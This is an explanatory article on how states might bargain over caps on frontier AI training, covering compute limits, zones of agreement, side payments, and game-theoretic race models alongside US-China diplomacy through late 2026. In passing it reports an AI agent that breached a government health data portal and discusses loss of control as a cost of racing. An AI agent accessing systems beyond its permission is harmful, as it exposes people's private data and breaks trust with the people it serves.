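# Bargaining among several states over limits on frontier AI training

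## The states, the limits and the basic terms of bargaining

Frontier AI training means training AI systems at or beyond the current limit of capability, which takes very large amounts of computing power. States could agree to restrict it, as they have agreed to restrict nuclear tests and certain missiles. Whether they will is a bargaining problem, and bargaining theory, coalition theory and past treaties are all relevant to it. As of December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither commitment restricts what anyone may train.

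### What a training limit is

A training limit is a treaty rule that caps, slows or pauses frontier AI training. The most concrete kind sets a maximum amount of computation per training run, the long calculation that turns data into a working model. Engineers measure a run by its total arithmetic operations, which equal the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. If the cap were 10^25 operations, ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days, and twenty thousand chips would reach it in half that time. A cap that rises on a schedule slows training, while a cap at the size of the largest runs so far comes close to a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty around a cap of this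 kind.

Computation is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Better training methods get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed cap restrains capability less each year. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how to revise the cap as well as on its initial level.

A state that would not adopt such a rule alone may still want to adopt it jointly. Suppose there are three invented states, where A leads in AI, B follows, and C has a smaller programme. Each state's payoff is 0 if all three race without restriction, and above or below 0 if it does better or worse than that. If A stops alone, B catches up, and A loses its lead while still facing whatever dangers B's systems bring. If B stops alone, it falls further behind. If both stop, neither loses ground to the other and both face a smaller chance of a disaster, so both may end up above 0. But a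 leader that cares enough about winning could still prefer the race, and if C goes on training, it reduces what A and B gain from stopping.

Both views had prominent defenders in September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown and arguing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. President Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins". If that is literally true, a joint limit is worth very little to the leading state.

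### Which states matter, and for what

The United States and China, the two leading powers, can each defeat a limit by continuing frontier training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said at a panel discussion there that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, the American broadcaster VOA reported. A state with no hope of catching up might accept a freeze in return for few concessions.

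Some other governments control the supply of chips or the equipment for making them. A Dutch company builds the most advanced lithography machines, factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, and Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials and memory. These governments could help to enforce a limit by withholding exports, or undermine it by allowing sales to buyers outside the agreement. The United States has already brought several of them into Pax Silica, a group it leads on the AI supply chain. Taiwan would be difficult to include in an agreement because Beijing would almost certainly refuse to recognise its signature.

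States with smaller programmes, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, are in C's position in the example. Their own training runs might be well below a cap at first, but their programmes can grow, and they can also host chips for foreign organisations. The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on Chinese organisations that rent advanced processors in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A training limit between two states would leave a similar gap, because organisations from those states could rent processors in a third.

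Most states develop no frontier AI but still bear the risk. According to VOA, Australia's government said in 2026 that an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) built by the US company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. States in this position would gain from a limit regardless of who signed it, but they have no frontier training to give up in exchange.

### The terms, from the sale of a car

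A private car sale illustrates most of the basic terms of bargaining. The seller has an offer of £4,000 from a dealer, and the buyer has found an equally good car at a garage for £5,000. These are their outside options, the best each can do without the other. The seller won't accept less than £4,000 and the buyer won't pay more than £5,000, so the prices in between make up the zone of agreement, also called the zone of possible agreement.

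A party's reservation value is the least it must get from a deal to prefer the deal to its outside option. The seller's is £4,000. If the car is worth £7,000 to the buyer in use, buying from the garage would leave her £2,000 ahead, so her reservation value is £2,000. The surplus is the total value of the deal minus the sum of the reservation values. Here it is £7,000 minus £6,000, or £1,000. The price only determines how the two parties split it. At £4,600, the seller gets £600 of the surplus and the buyer gets £400. If the dealer had offered the seller £5,300, the surplus would have been negative and no price would have suited both parties.

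States bargain over how high the cap is, how long it lasts, who inspects whom and what anyone gets in return, rather than over a single price. They also weigh security and prestige, which have no common unit of measurement. A more fundamental difference is that a state's outside option depends on what the other states do after it refuses, whereas the dealer's £4,000 doesn't depend on what the buyer does next. If C stays out and A and B go back to racing as a result, C gets 0. If A and B restrain themselves anyway, C may do rather well.

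People who disagree about an AI treaty are often answering different questions. One is whether mutually acceptable terms exist, which depends on the states' outside options and the surplus from an agreement.

The parties may still fail to find those terms. The seller does not know about the garage, and he has good reason to invent a second dealer. Private information, which one side has about its own interests or capabilities and the other lacks, can prevent a sale that would have suited both. States have more to hide than car sellers, including how far their laboratories have progressed and how much they fear an accident.

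The parties also have to keep the terms. A cash sale is completed at once, but a training limit would have to hold for years, when no higher authority could enforce it and each state would be tempted to train in secret. A treaty therefore requires that acceptable terms exist, that the parties agree on one set of them, and that they trust each other to comply. A government that refuses in public may see no acceptable terms, be holding out for better ones, or not believe that its rival would comply.

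### Where the US-China talks stand in December 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their governments' last official dialogue on AI was a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao (2026) called the gap since then remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

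Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced written commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI", and put the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Xinhua published the full Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Its three sentences on AI contain no limit on training, no inspections and no definition of an incident.

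The missing definition matters for the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using it. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

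US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel before the September summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he set out Washington's next aims, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reported remarks do not mention capping or slowing training.

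Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the best-known result of the meeting, but Bessent's spoken account is the only source for it, and VOA found that no written statement from the talks contained it. Xinhua's version of Xi's words, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". China's foreign ministry named no restrictions on military systems, and Washington has not explained whether a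 commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. TechRadar added that neither government has described how anyone would check compliance.

The understanding goes further than the one of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes that earlier understanding as the main advance of its period. But both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply fully with them and still train systems of any size.

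BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to set up "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, which sounds closer to a limit than the general talk of human control. However, VOA, Rediff and Centrum.cz do not use the phrase in their accounts of the meeting, and BigGo Finance does not say what the guardrails are, so the report is weak evidence of anything beyond that general talk.

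Little is on record about what came later. VOA had expected the next round of the dialogue around the APEC summit, but the reports from Shenzhen mention only the leaders' conversation, not a separate session of officials. On the day of the meeting, the details of the incident channel had not been settled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump has since said that Xi will come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A voluntary US accord from September covers outside auditors and internal controls but does not bind other states. Officials in Washington have met AI companies about it, and the companies want its independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026).

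### What the two governments say about slowing down

The only public hint that the leaders discussed a limit on training comes from Trump. The day after the September summit, he told reporters that he and Xi had had a "big talk" on the subject, and that what the Chinese want "is stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", as CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* reported. He also said that they had not spent much time on it. Xi may have proposed some form of restraint, but Trump may equally have been describing what he takes Chinese motives to be, and the published Chinese list contains no such proposal.

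Trump's position has barely changed. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said AI has "some bad elements" and needs watching, according to VOA. In early December he still said that nobody can put the brakes on AI development, iDNES.cz reported.

Beijing speaks more warmly of cooperation, but it has not endorsed a slowdown either. When reporters asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and called for "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times read the essay as a plan to contain China, which had some basis because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. If Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that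 cooperation look like?" Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to the Associated Press.

Each side has treated calls for restraint as a tool of the other. Trump called the fears behind them a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, ChinaTechNews.com reported, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of serving American interests. Some who favour the dialogue would keep limits out of it for now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice without arms-control-style negotiation.

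None of this settles whether acceptable terms exist. A government that would sign on the right terms has good reason to sound unwilling, just as the seller has reason to hide how low the dealer's offer was. The public record does show that by early December neither government had published a proposed cap, so neither had terms from the other to accept or refuse.

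## When several states share a zone of agreement

Even without a published cap, one can work out what a cap would have to do for each state before all of them would sign. This depends on how many states must sign and how many terms they must settle.

### The zone for any number of states

Let x stand for one complete set of treaty terms, u_i(x) for the value of those terms to state i, and r_i for that state's reservation value. The zone of agreement consists of every x for which

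u_i(x) ≥ r_i for each state i that has to sign.

A proposal x is outside the zone if it leaves even one state below its reservation value, however much the others would gain, because a majority of states cannot bind one that has not consented. In the opening essay of *International Negotiation*, edited by Bendahmane and McDonald (1984), the political scientist I. William Zartman described negotiation as joint decision-making in which the only rule, if there is one, is unanimity. He thought this particularly common in international relations.

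The zone is a set of possible treaties because negotiators can always arrange an arms treaty in many different ways, as Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*. A government that rejects a cap of 10^25 operations may accept one of 10^26, or may accept the lower cap if it expires after three years.

The value u_i(x) doesn't have to be a sum of money. Sebenius (1983) observed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that a head of delegation who judges one package better than another is already comparing their values. Analysts have put numbers on such judgements in real cases. Sebenius mentions the negotiations over the Panama Canal and over base rights in the Philippines, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa covered in a 1982 book. The definition above only requires each state to compare packages with its own alternative, so nobody has to compare A's security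 with B's.

From outside, an empty zone of agreement and a badly run negotiation look the same, since both end without a treaty. After several years of failed nuclear talks with Iran, usually blamed on hostility, misperception and poor tactics, Sebenius and Singh argued in a study that there might have been no deal that all sides preferred to their alternatives. They said analysts should check this before redesigning the talks. Iran and six powers did conclude a deal in 2015. Either acceptable terms had existed all along or the parties' alternatives had changed, and the failed rounds alone could not show which.

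### What side payments change

In the example of the three invented states, an unrestricted race is again worth 0 to each. Suppose a cap on all three is worth +4 to A, +3 to B and −1 to C. The cap makes C safer too, but C gives up the growth of its young programme, which it values slightly more than the added safety. If any refusal sends all three back to the race, every state's reservation value is 0. C therefore refuses, and these terms lie outside the zone of agreement, even though the three states together would gain 6.

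A cap on A and B alone is worth +2 to A and +1 to B. They gain less because C goes on training.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | 0 | 0 | 0 | no treaty |
| Cap on A and B only | +2 | +1 | outside | +3 |
| Cap on all three, no payments | +4 | +3 | −1 | +6 |
| Cap on all three, A pays C 2 and B pays C 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |

The last row shows how a side payment can make the wider cap acceptable to all three states. C needs at least 1 to get back to 0. A can pay at most 4 and B at most 3 before they would rather race. Any total transfer to C between 1 and 7 therefore leaves all three at least as well off as in the race, provided that neither A nor B pays more than it gains.

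The general condition takes two steps to derive. Let t_i be the net payment that state i receives, negative if it pays. One state's receipt is another's expense, so the payments sum to zero. Each state now needs u_i(x) + t_i ≥ r_i. Adding these inequalities across all the states makes the payments cancel and leaves

sum of u_i(x) ≥ sum of r_i.

So payments can work only if the total value is at least the sum of the reservation values. When it is, the states can bring each member exactly to its reservation value and then divide the surplus, which in the example is 6 − 0 = 6. If C had stood to lose 8 instead of 1, the total would have been −1, and no payments could have made the cap acceptable to everyone.

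This is a much weaker requirement than the one without payments, and it does not determine who gets the surplus. A transfer of 1 leaves C at 0 and A and B with the whole 6 between them, while a transfer of 7 gives all 6 to C. The three states share an interest in reaching an agreement but have opposed interests over which one. A and B also have to settle how to divide the payment. At a transfer of 1, either could pay alone and each would prefer that the other did, but above 4 neither could pay alone.

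The distribution of the gains matters as much as their size. If the same total of 6 were split evenly, with 2 for each state, all three would sign without payments. *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons* (Parson and Zeckhauser, 1995) found that asymmetry between states affects which of them join environmental agreements. Frontier AI is highly asymmetric, with two states far ahead and most others training no frontier models.

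Calling the payments "unrestricted" assumes that a unit of value given up by A arrives as a unit of value in C, and that there is no upper limit on what states can transfer. Real transfers lose value on the way. A's parliament may resent paying a foreign government, and C's government may want a national AI industry that money does not replace. If C gets only a fraction k of what A and B give up, the deal in the example still works as long as 7k is at least 1, so k can fall to one seventh. This margin is wide because of the numbers chosen. If A gained 1 and B gained 0.5, k would have to be at least two thirds.

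The form of compensation can cause problems too. C might most want advanced chips, but they would make it easier for C to break the cap later, so A may value withholding them more than C values receiving them. A concession on a separate issue, such as tariffs, can also compensate C.

### How the number of terms matters

Suppose side payments have persuaded C to agree to a cap in principle, and the states only have to settle its level. Each state has a lowest and a highest cap it would accept. A cap below this range would make the state give up too much useful training, and a cap above it would reduce the danger too little to justify the inspections. In units of 10^25 operations, suppose A accepts caps from 4 to 12, B from 3 to 9, and C from 1 to 7.

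A and B overlap from 4 to 9, A and C from 4 to 7, and B and C from 3 to 7. All three overlap from 4 to 7. Whenever every pair of ranges overlaps, there is an overlap common to all of them. The highest lower end here is A's 4, and the lowest upper end is C's 7. Because A and C overlap, A's lower end cannot be above C's upper end. Every state's range starts at or below 4 and ends at or above 7, so every state accepts everything from 4 to 7. *Voting in Agreeable Societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) gives this proof for voters who each approve an interval on a left–right scale, and it works unchanged for any number of states.

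If ten states are negotiating only the height of the cap and no cap is acceptable to all of them, then at least two of them have acceptable ranges that don't overlap. Separate talks between each pair of states would reveal which ones.

This stops being true when the treaty has a second term. Let inspection depth be the number of tenths of each state's large data centres that inspectors may enter, so that a depth of 4 opens 40% of them. Take new preferences for the three states:

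- A will accept a low cap only with deep inspection, because a secret breach by B would then cost it more. It requires the cap and the depth to add up to at least 10.
- B wants to protect its secrets and accepts a depth of at most 4.
- C wants to keep the leaders within reach and accepts a cap of at most 4.

| Package | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap 8, depth 3 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
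| Cap 3, depth 8 | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| Cap 3, depth 3 | refuses | accepts | accepts |

Every pair of states has a package that suits both, but no package suits all three. B and C will jointly allow at most a cap of 4 and a depth of 4, which add up to 8, and A needs 10. For all three to agree, at least one must compromise. A could settle for 8, B could allow a depth of 6, C could allow a cap of 6, or all three could give up two thirds of a point each.

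It would be hard to say which state is being unreasonable, because the apparent dispute depends on which term the negotiators fix first. If they fix the inspection depth at 4 first, A needs a cap of at least 6 and C allows at most 4, so A and C appear deadlocked over the cap and B appears cooperative. If they fix the cap at 4 first, A and B appear deadlocked over inspections.

Helly's theorem, which the mathematician Eduard Helly proved in 1913, makes it possible to establish that all the states share a zone of agreement by checking small groups of them. The theorem applies to convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The set of packages a state would accept is convex if the state would also accept any compromise between two of them. When there are more convex sets than dimensions, and every d + 1 of the sets have a point in common in a space of d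 dimensions, all of them do. Each treaty term is one dimension, so it is enough to check every pair of states for a treaty with one term and every group of three for a treaty with two.

The second rule doesn't help in the three-state example, because the only group of three is the whole set, but it would help a larger conference. Ten states with two terms to settle could test the 120 possible groups of three, and if every group had a package acceptable to its members, some package would be acceptable to all ten. With three terms, they would have to test groups of four. With ten terms, the rule no longer helps, and the states can find out whether a deal exists only by testing all ten together.

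Actual training limits would have many terms, and as negotiators add matters to settle, success in bilateral talks becomes weaker evidence about a wider treaty. Touval observed in *Multilateral Negotiation* that one can logically break a system of three or more parties into pairs. Parson and Zeckhauser noted that most formal work on bargaining uses two-party models even when the problem has many parties. That simplification can hide the kind of deadlock shown in the table.

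Trade-offs between terms can hide the lack of a package that all the states accept, even when every pair of states can agree. If each state judged the cap and the inspections separately, with a fixed range for each, its acceptable packages would form a rectangle. Berg and colleagues note that if every pair of rectangles overlaps, all of them share a common point, in any number of dimensions. If A replaced its sliding demand with fixed minimums that added up to 10, such as a cap of at least 6 and a depth of at least 4, one of the minimums would exceed 4, and A would openly conflict with C or with B. A's flexibility lets it reach terms with each of them separately, but does not by itself produce terms that suit both at once.

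Extra terms can also create a zone of agreement where there was none. *International Negotiation* recounts a case from the end of the 1973 war, when Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army that needed food and medicine. Both governments wanted to control the supply road, so they had no zone of agreement on that question alone. Henry Kissinger, the mediator, worked out that Israel needed actual control, to be sure that no military material passed, while Egypt needed Israel not to appear in control. He could then build a formula around those two needs. Data centre inspections may allow a similar division between what the inspectors learn and whose officials visibly carry out the inspections.

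States can also ask how close they are to agreement when no single cap suits everyone. Suppose they are negotiating only one term, and that among any three states at least two accept a common cap. Berg and colleagues proved that some cap then suits at least half of all the states. Their proof also produces two caps such that every state accepts at least one. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) studies the general problem of how many options a group needs for everyone to approve of at least one.

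The obvious application would be a treaty with a higher cap for some members than for others, but it has two problems. First, agreement from only half the states is a poor result if that half excludes A or B. Second, a state usually accepts a cap of 4 on the understanding that its rivals face the same cap, so its answer may change if they are allowed 8.

### Where the assumptions fail

Helly's theorem needs convex sets, but the set of treaty terms a state accepts can fail to be convex in at least two ways. One is that a state may accept either extreme but not the middle. Suppose A accepts a cap of 2 or less, which nearly ends the danger, or 8 or more, which barely restricts A, but nothing in between, where A would lose its lead without becoming much safer. B accepts 1 to 5, and C accepts 4 to 9. A and B can agree on a cap from 1 to 2, A and C on 8 to 9, and B and C on 4 to 5. No cap is acceptable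 to all three, even though the treaty has only one term. *Approval Voting in Product Societies* (2017) contains a similar failure for options arranged around a circle, where three arcs overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

Terms that come in whole steps cause a different problem, because a compromise between two packages may not exist. Suppose a treaty must settle whether the cap covers military systems and whether it rises each year. These two yes-or-no questions allow four possible packages. If four states each object to a different one, any three can agree on the package that only the fourth dislikes, but no package is acceptable to all four. With d whole-number terms, the size of the groups that must be checked for agreement rises from d + 1 states to 2^d, which is four for two terms and eight for three.

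The less obvious assumption, which probably fails more often, is that each state's acceptable set stays the same whoever else signs. A cap is worth more to A when it also binds C. In the example, A and B together gain 3 from a cap on themselves and 7 from a cap on all three.

Testing pairs of states can then give the wrong answer even when there is only one term to settle. If C is outside the agreement, A might insist on a cap between 6 and 8 to keep some room against C, while B accepts only 3 to 5. These ranges don't overlap, so a mediator who started with A and B would give up. If C is included, A might accept 4 to 8, B 3 to 7 and C 4 to 9, so any cap from 4 to 7 suits all three. Two states may also be able to agree on terms that fail when a third joins. For example, B may be willing to admit inspectors from A to its data centres but not inspectors from both A and C, who could compare their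 findings.

Reservation values change for the same reason. The range of 1 to 7 for payments to C depends on the assumption that C's refusal would restore the race. If A and B would go ahead without C, they would still get 2 and 1, so they would pay C at most 4 (7 minus 3). The minimum C demands may rise, because its refusal would no longer restore the race.

### What an added state takes away and brings

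If one more state joins the talks and nothing else changes, the new zone consists of the packages in the old zone that the newcomer also accepts, so it cannot be larger than the old one. When the talks covered only the height of the cap, A and B could agree on anything from 4 to 9, and adding C narrowed the range to 4 to 7.

If that were the whole story, negotiators would keep every treaty as small as possible. But a newcomer that changes what the treaty achieves also changes every u_i(x), so the old zone is no longer the right one to compare with. C's signature raises A's gain from 2 to 4 and B's from 1 to 3. It costs C 1. Without side payments, including C turns an agreement that A and B would both sign into one that C rejects. With them, it doubles the surplus from 3 to 6, if C would otherwise get 0. In general, an added state increases the surplus when

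increase in the other members' gains > newcomer's reservation value − newcomer's gain from the cap.

In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Touval distinguished between parties that a negotiation must include because their contribution is necessary and parties that could spoil the result if left out. A and B are plainly the first kind, because there is little left to limit without them. C is more of a potential spoiler. A state that trains no frontier systems and hosts no large data centres is neither, and the inequality gives little reason to delay the treaty until it signs. Such a state may still be useful if it can help to pay C.

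Sebenius treated both the issues and the parties in a negotiation as things that negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of agreement, or simply give one side an advantage, and he analysed adding and removing parties along similar lines. A state that dislikes a likely agreement between two others could therefore try to block it by pressing to include another state that is sure to object.

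In one of Sebenius's worked examples, a zone of agreement appears only because more parties join. The owner of a business wants to sell it, and its future value is uncertain. Suppose the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so the variance is 400. A cautious person values such a gamble at less than its average, and in Sebenius's formula the deduction is half the person's risk aversion times the variance. If the owner's risk aversion is 0.05, the deduction is 10 and the owner will sell for 90 or more. A more cautious buyer, with a risk aversion of 0.1, deducts 20 and will pay at most 80, so the two have no zone of agreement.

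If the buyer brings in partners with the same attitude to risk and they split the business equally, the total deduction shrinks. Each partner's deduction depends on the variance, so it falls with the square of its share, and the total for n partners is 20/n. Two partners will together pay up to 90, which just meets the owner's price. Four will pay up to 95, which opens a range of 5. As the number of partners grows, the range approaches 10, the owner's full deduction.

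Some of the costs of a training limit can be shared in this way. If nobody knows how much compensation C will eventually need, several cautious states may be willing to underwrite a fund that none would underwrite alone. Unlike the loss from a failed business, which four owners can split into quarters, the harm to each country from an AI catastrophe that reached all of them would not shrink because more governments had signed. Extra signatories can reduce the danger from AI only by bringing more training under the cap or by helping to enforce it.

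Sebenius also warned that larger negotiations bring unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues, and take more effort to organise and to gather information for. Widening the talks is therefore worthwhile only up to a point. In the example, C adds 3 to the surplus, so A and B should want to include it only if the extra burden of negotiating with C, and of checking what it does afterwards, is less than 3.

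## Whether restraint beats racing: what the models find

The surplus of 6 in the example depends on the assumption that A gains 4 and B gains 3 when all three states observe a cap. If A would rather race, there may be no treaty for C to join. Researchers have built several models of when leading states would prefer joint restraint and when they would stick to it.

### Four orderings of the payoffs

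This example leaves out C for now. A and B each choose between restraining their training and racing. If both race, each still gets 0. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

| Situation | Both restrain | This state races alone | This state restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (A and B alike) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Trust game (A and B alike) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
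| Harmony (A and B alike) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-sided pause: A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-sided pause: B | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both still prefer joint restraint to a race, so a zone of agreement exists and a treaty is possible. After signing, each state would gain 1 by cheating, so the treaty has to make a cheater lose more than 1.

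In a trust game, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, a state that expects its rival to comply wants to comply too. If state A thinks its rival B will comply with probability q, restraint is worth 2q − 2(1 − q) to A and racing is worth q. A therefore complies if q is above two thirds. The treaty needs enough inspection to give both sides that confidence, but it doesn't need penalties.

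Under harmony, each state restrains itself whatever the other does, and a treaty only records what both would do anyway.

In the one-sided pause, A restrains itself whatever B does, so B can race and collect 1.5. B's reservation value is therefore 1.5 rather than 0, and joint restraint gives it only 1. B needs a side payment of at least 0.5 to join. A gains 1.5 if B joins, so it can make that payment and still benefit.

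Both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race in every row of the table. If A preferred the race, it would sign a treaty only in return for compensation. If both preferred it, no treaty could satisfy them, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Anyone who says that racing is the better policy for both powers is claiming that they are in deadlock, which some of the models rule out by assumption.

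### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust game. They accept for the sake of argument the two beliefs that usually motivate the race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

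They then consider what those beliefs imply. If the advantage is decisive, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people in command of it would hold the same power over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect. Given these dangers, each state would prefer that nobody build such a system, and would race only if it expected the other to.

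This argument is effective against people who hold both beliefs, but weaker against a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth or expects military gains to come gradually. The paper's payoff table also needs a correction. Read in the usual order, it gives a state 2 for restraining alone and 1 for a joint race, which makes it a harmony game. Swapping the payoffs in the two outcomes where only one state restrains itself produces the trust game that the text describes.

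The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. If each side could still retaliate after an attack, the decision to use them is, under a few assumptions, a stag hunt, and both sides hold back as long as each is assured that the other will. So people disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. Training a powerful AI system may have different payoffs from using one against a rival.

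Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, set out a condition that separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Let F be the payoff from reaching AGI first and S the payoff from coming second. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, and a country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

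(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

and a trust game when the inequality runs the other way. Suppose that F is 100, S is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a slower rival then raises a country's chance of winning by 0.2, which is worth 12. If c is 5, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 20, both can stay at baseline as long as each trusts the other.

The dispute is largely about the size of c. In this model, joint restraint beats a joint race by exactly c, however small c is, so deadlock cannot arise. Harmony cannot arise either, because once one country accelerates, both incur c, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too.

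In a version with repeated rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investment until it does. When c is 5, the temptation to accelerate exceeds the cost by 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds only if a country earns about 0.8 more per round by sticking to baseline than by accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must earn 7 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Slower development also seems unlikely to earn more before AGI arrives, although investors might welcome lower spending.

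*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, reaches a gloomier result for the United States and China. Cooperation yields the most economic growth, but in the basic game each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Breakthrough weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support cooperation if the interim rewards are right, so repeated contact between two powers is not reassuring in itself.

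### When a pause would be stable

Formal work on the subject goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competing teams skimp on safety to finish first, and knowing more about rivals' progress can increase the danger. But the cost of a disaster could not exceed the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that ceiling in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not had peer review. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four variables:

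- The capability gap, Δ, measures the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, written here as L, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so L = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Racing gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

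The four "worlds" match the table above fairly closely. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, meaning neither state gains by changing its choice alone. In Preemption, only the joint race is stable; this category includes the prisoner's dilemma but is slightly wider. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in the appendix show how the worlds depend on L, for example when W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values the paper uses for fierce and well-informed rivals.

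| Position | Only a race is stable | In between | Only a joint pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level pegging | L below 1.6 | Trust, from 1.6 to 8.9 | L above 8.9 |
| Δ = 0.2 (88% chance for the frontrunner) | L below 1.4 | Subversion, from 1.4 to 3.6 | L above 3.6 |

If the states are level, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. Both changes make racing less tempting, the first because a win brings less and the second because a burst of speed is less likely to secure a win.

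Under the model's formulas, a treaty could still be possible in the subversion case if the frontrunner pays the laggard to pause. With Δ = 0.2 and L = 3, the laggard gets 0.15 by racing against a paused frontrunner and 0.12 from a joint pause. The frontrunner gets 0.45 if it pauses alone and 0.88 if both pause. A side payment between 0.03 and 0.43 would therefore leave both better off than if the frontrunner paused alone, provided the laggard then kept its word.

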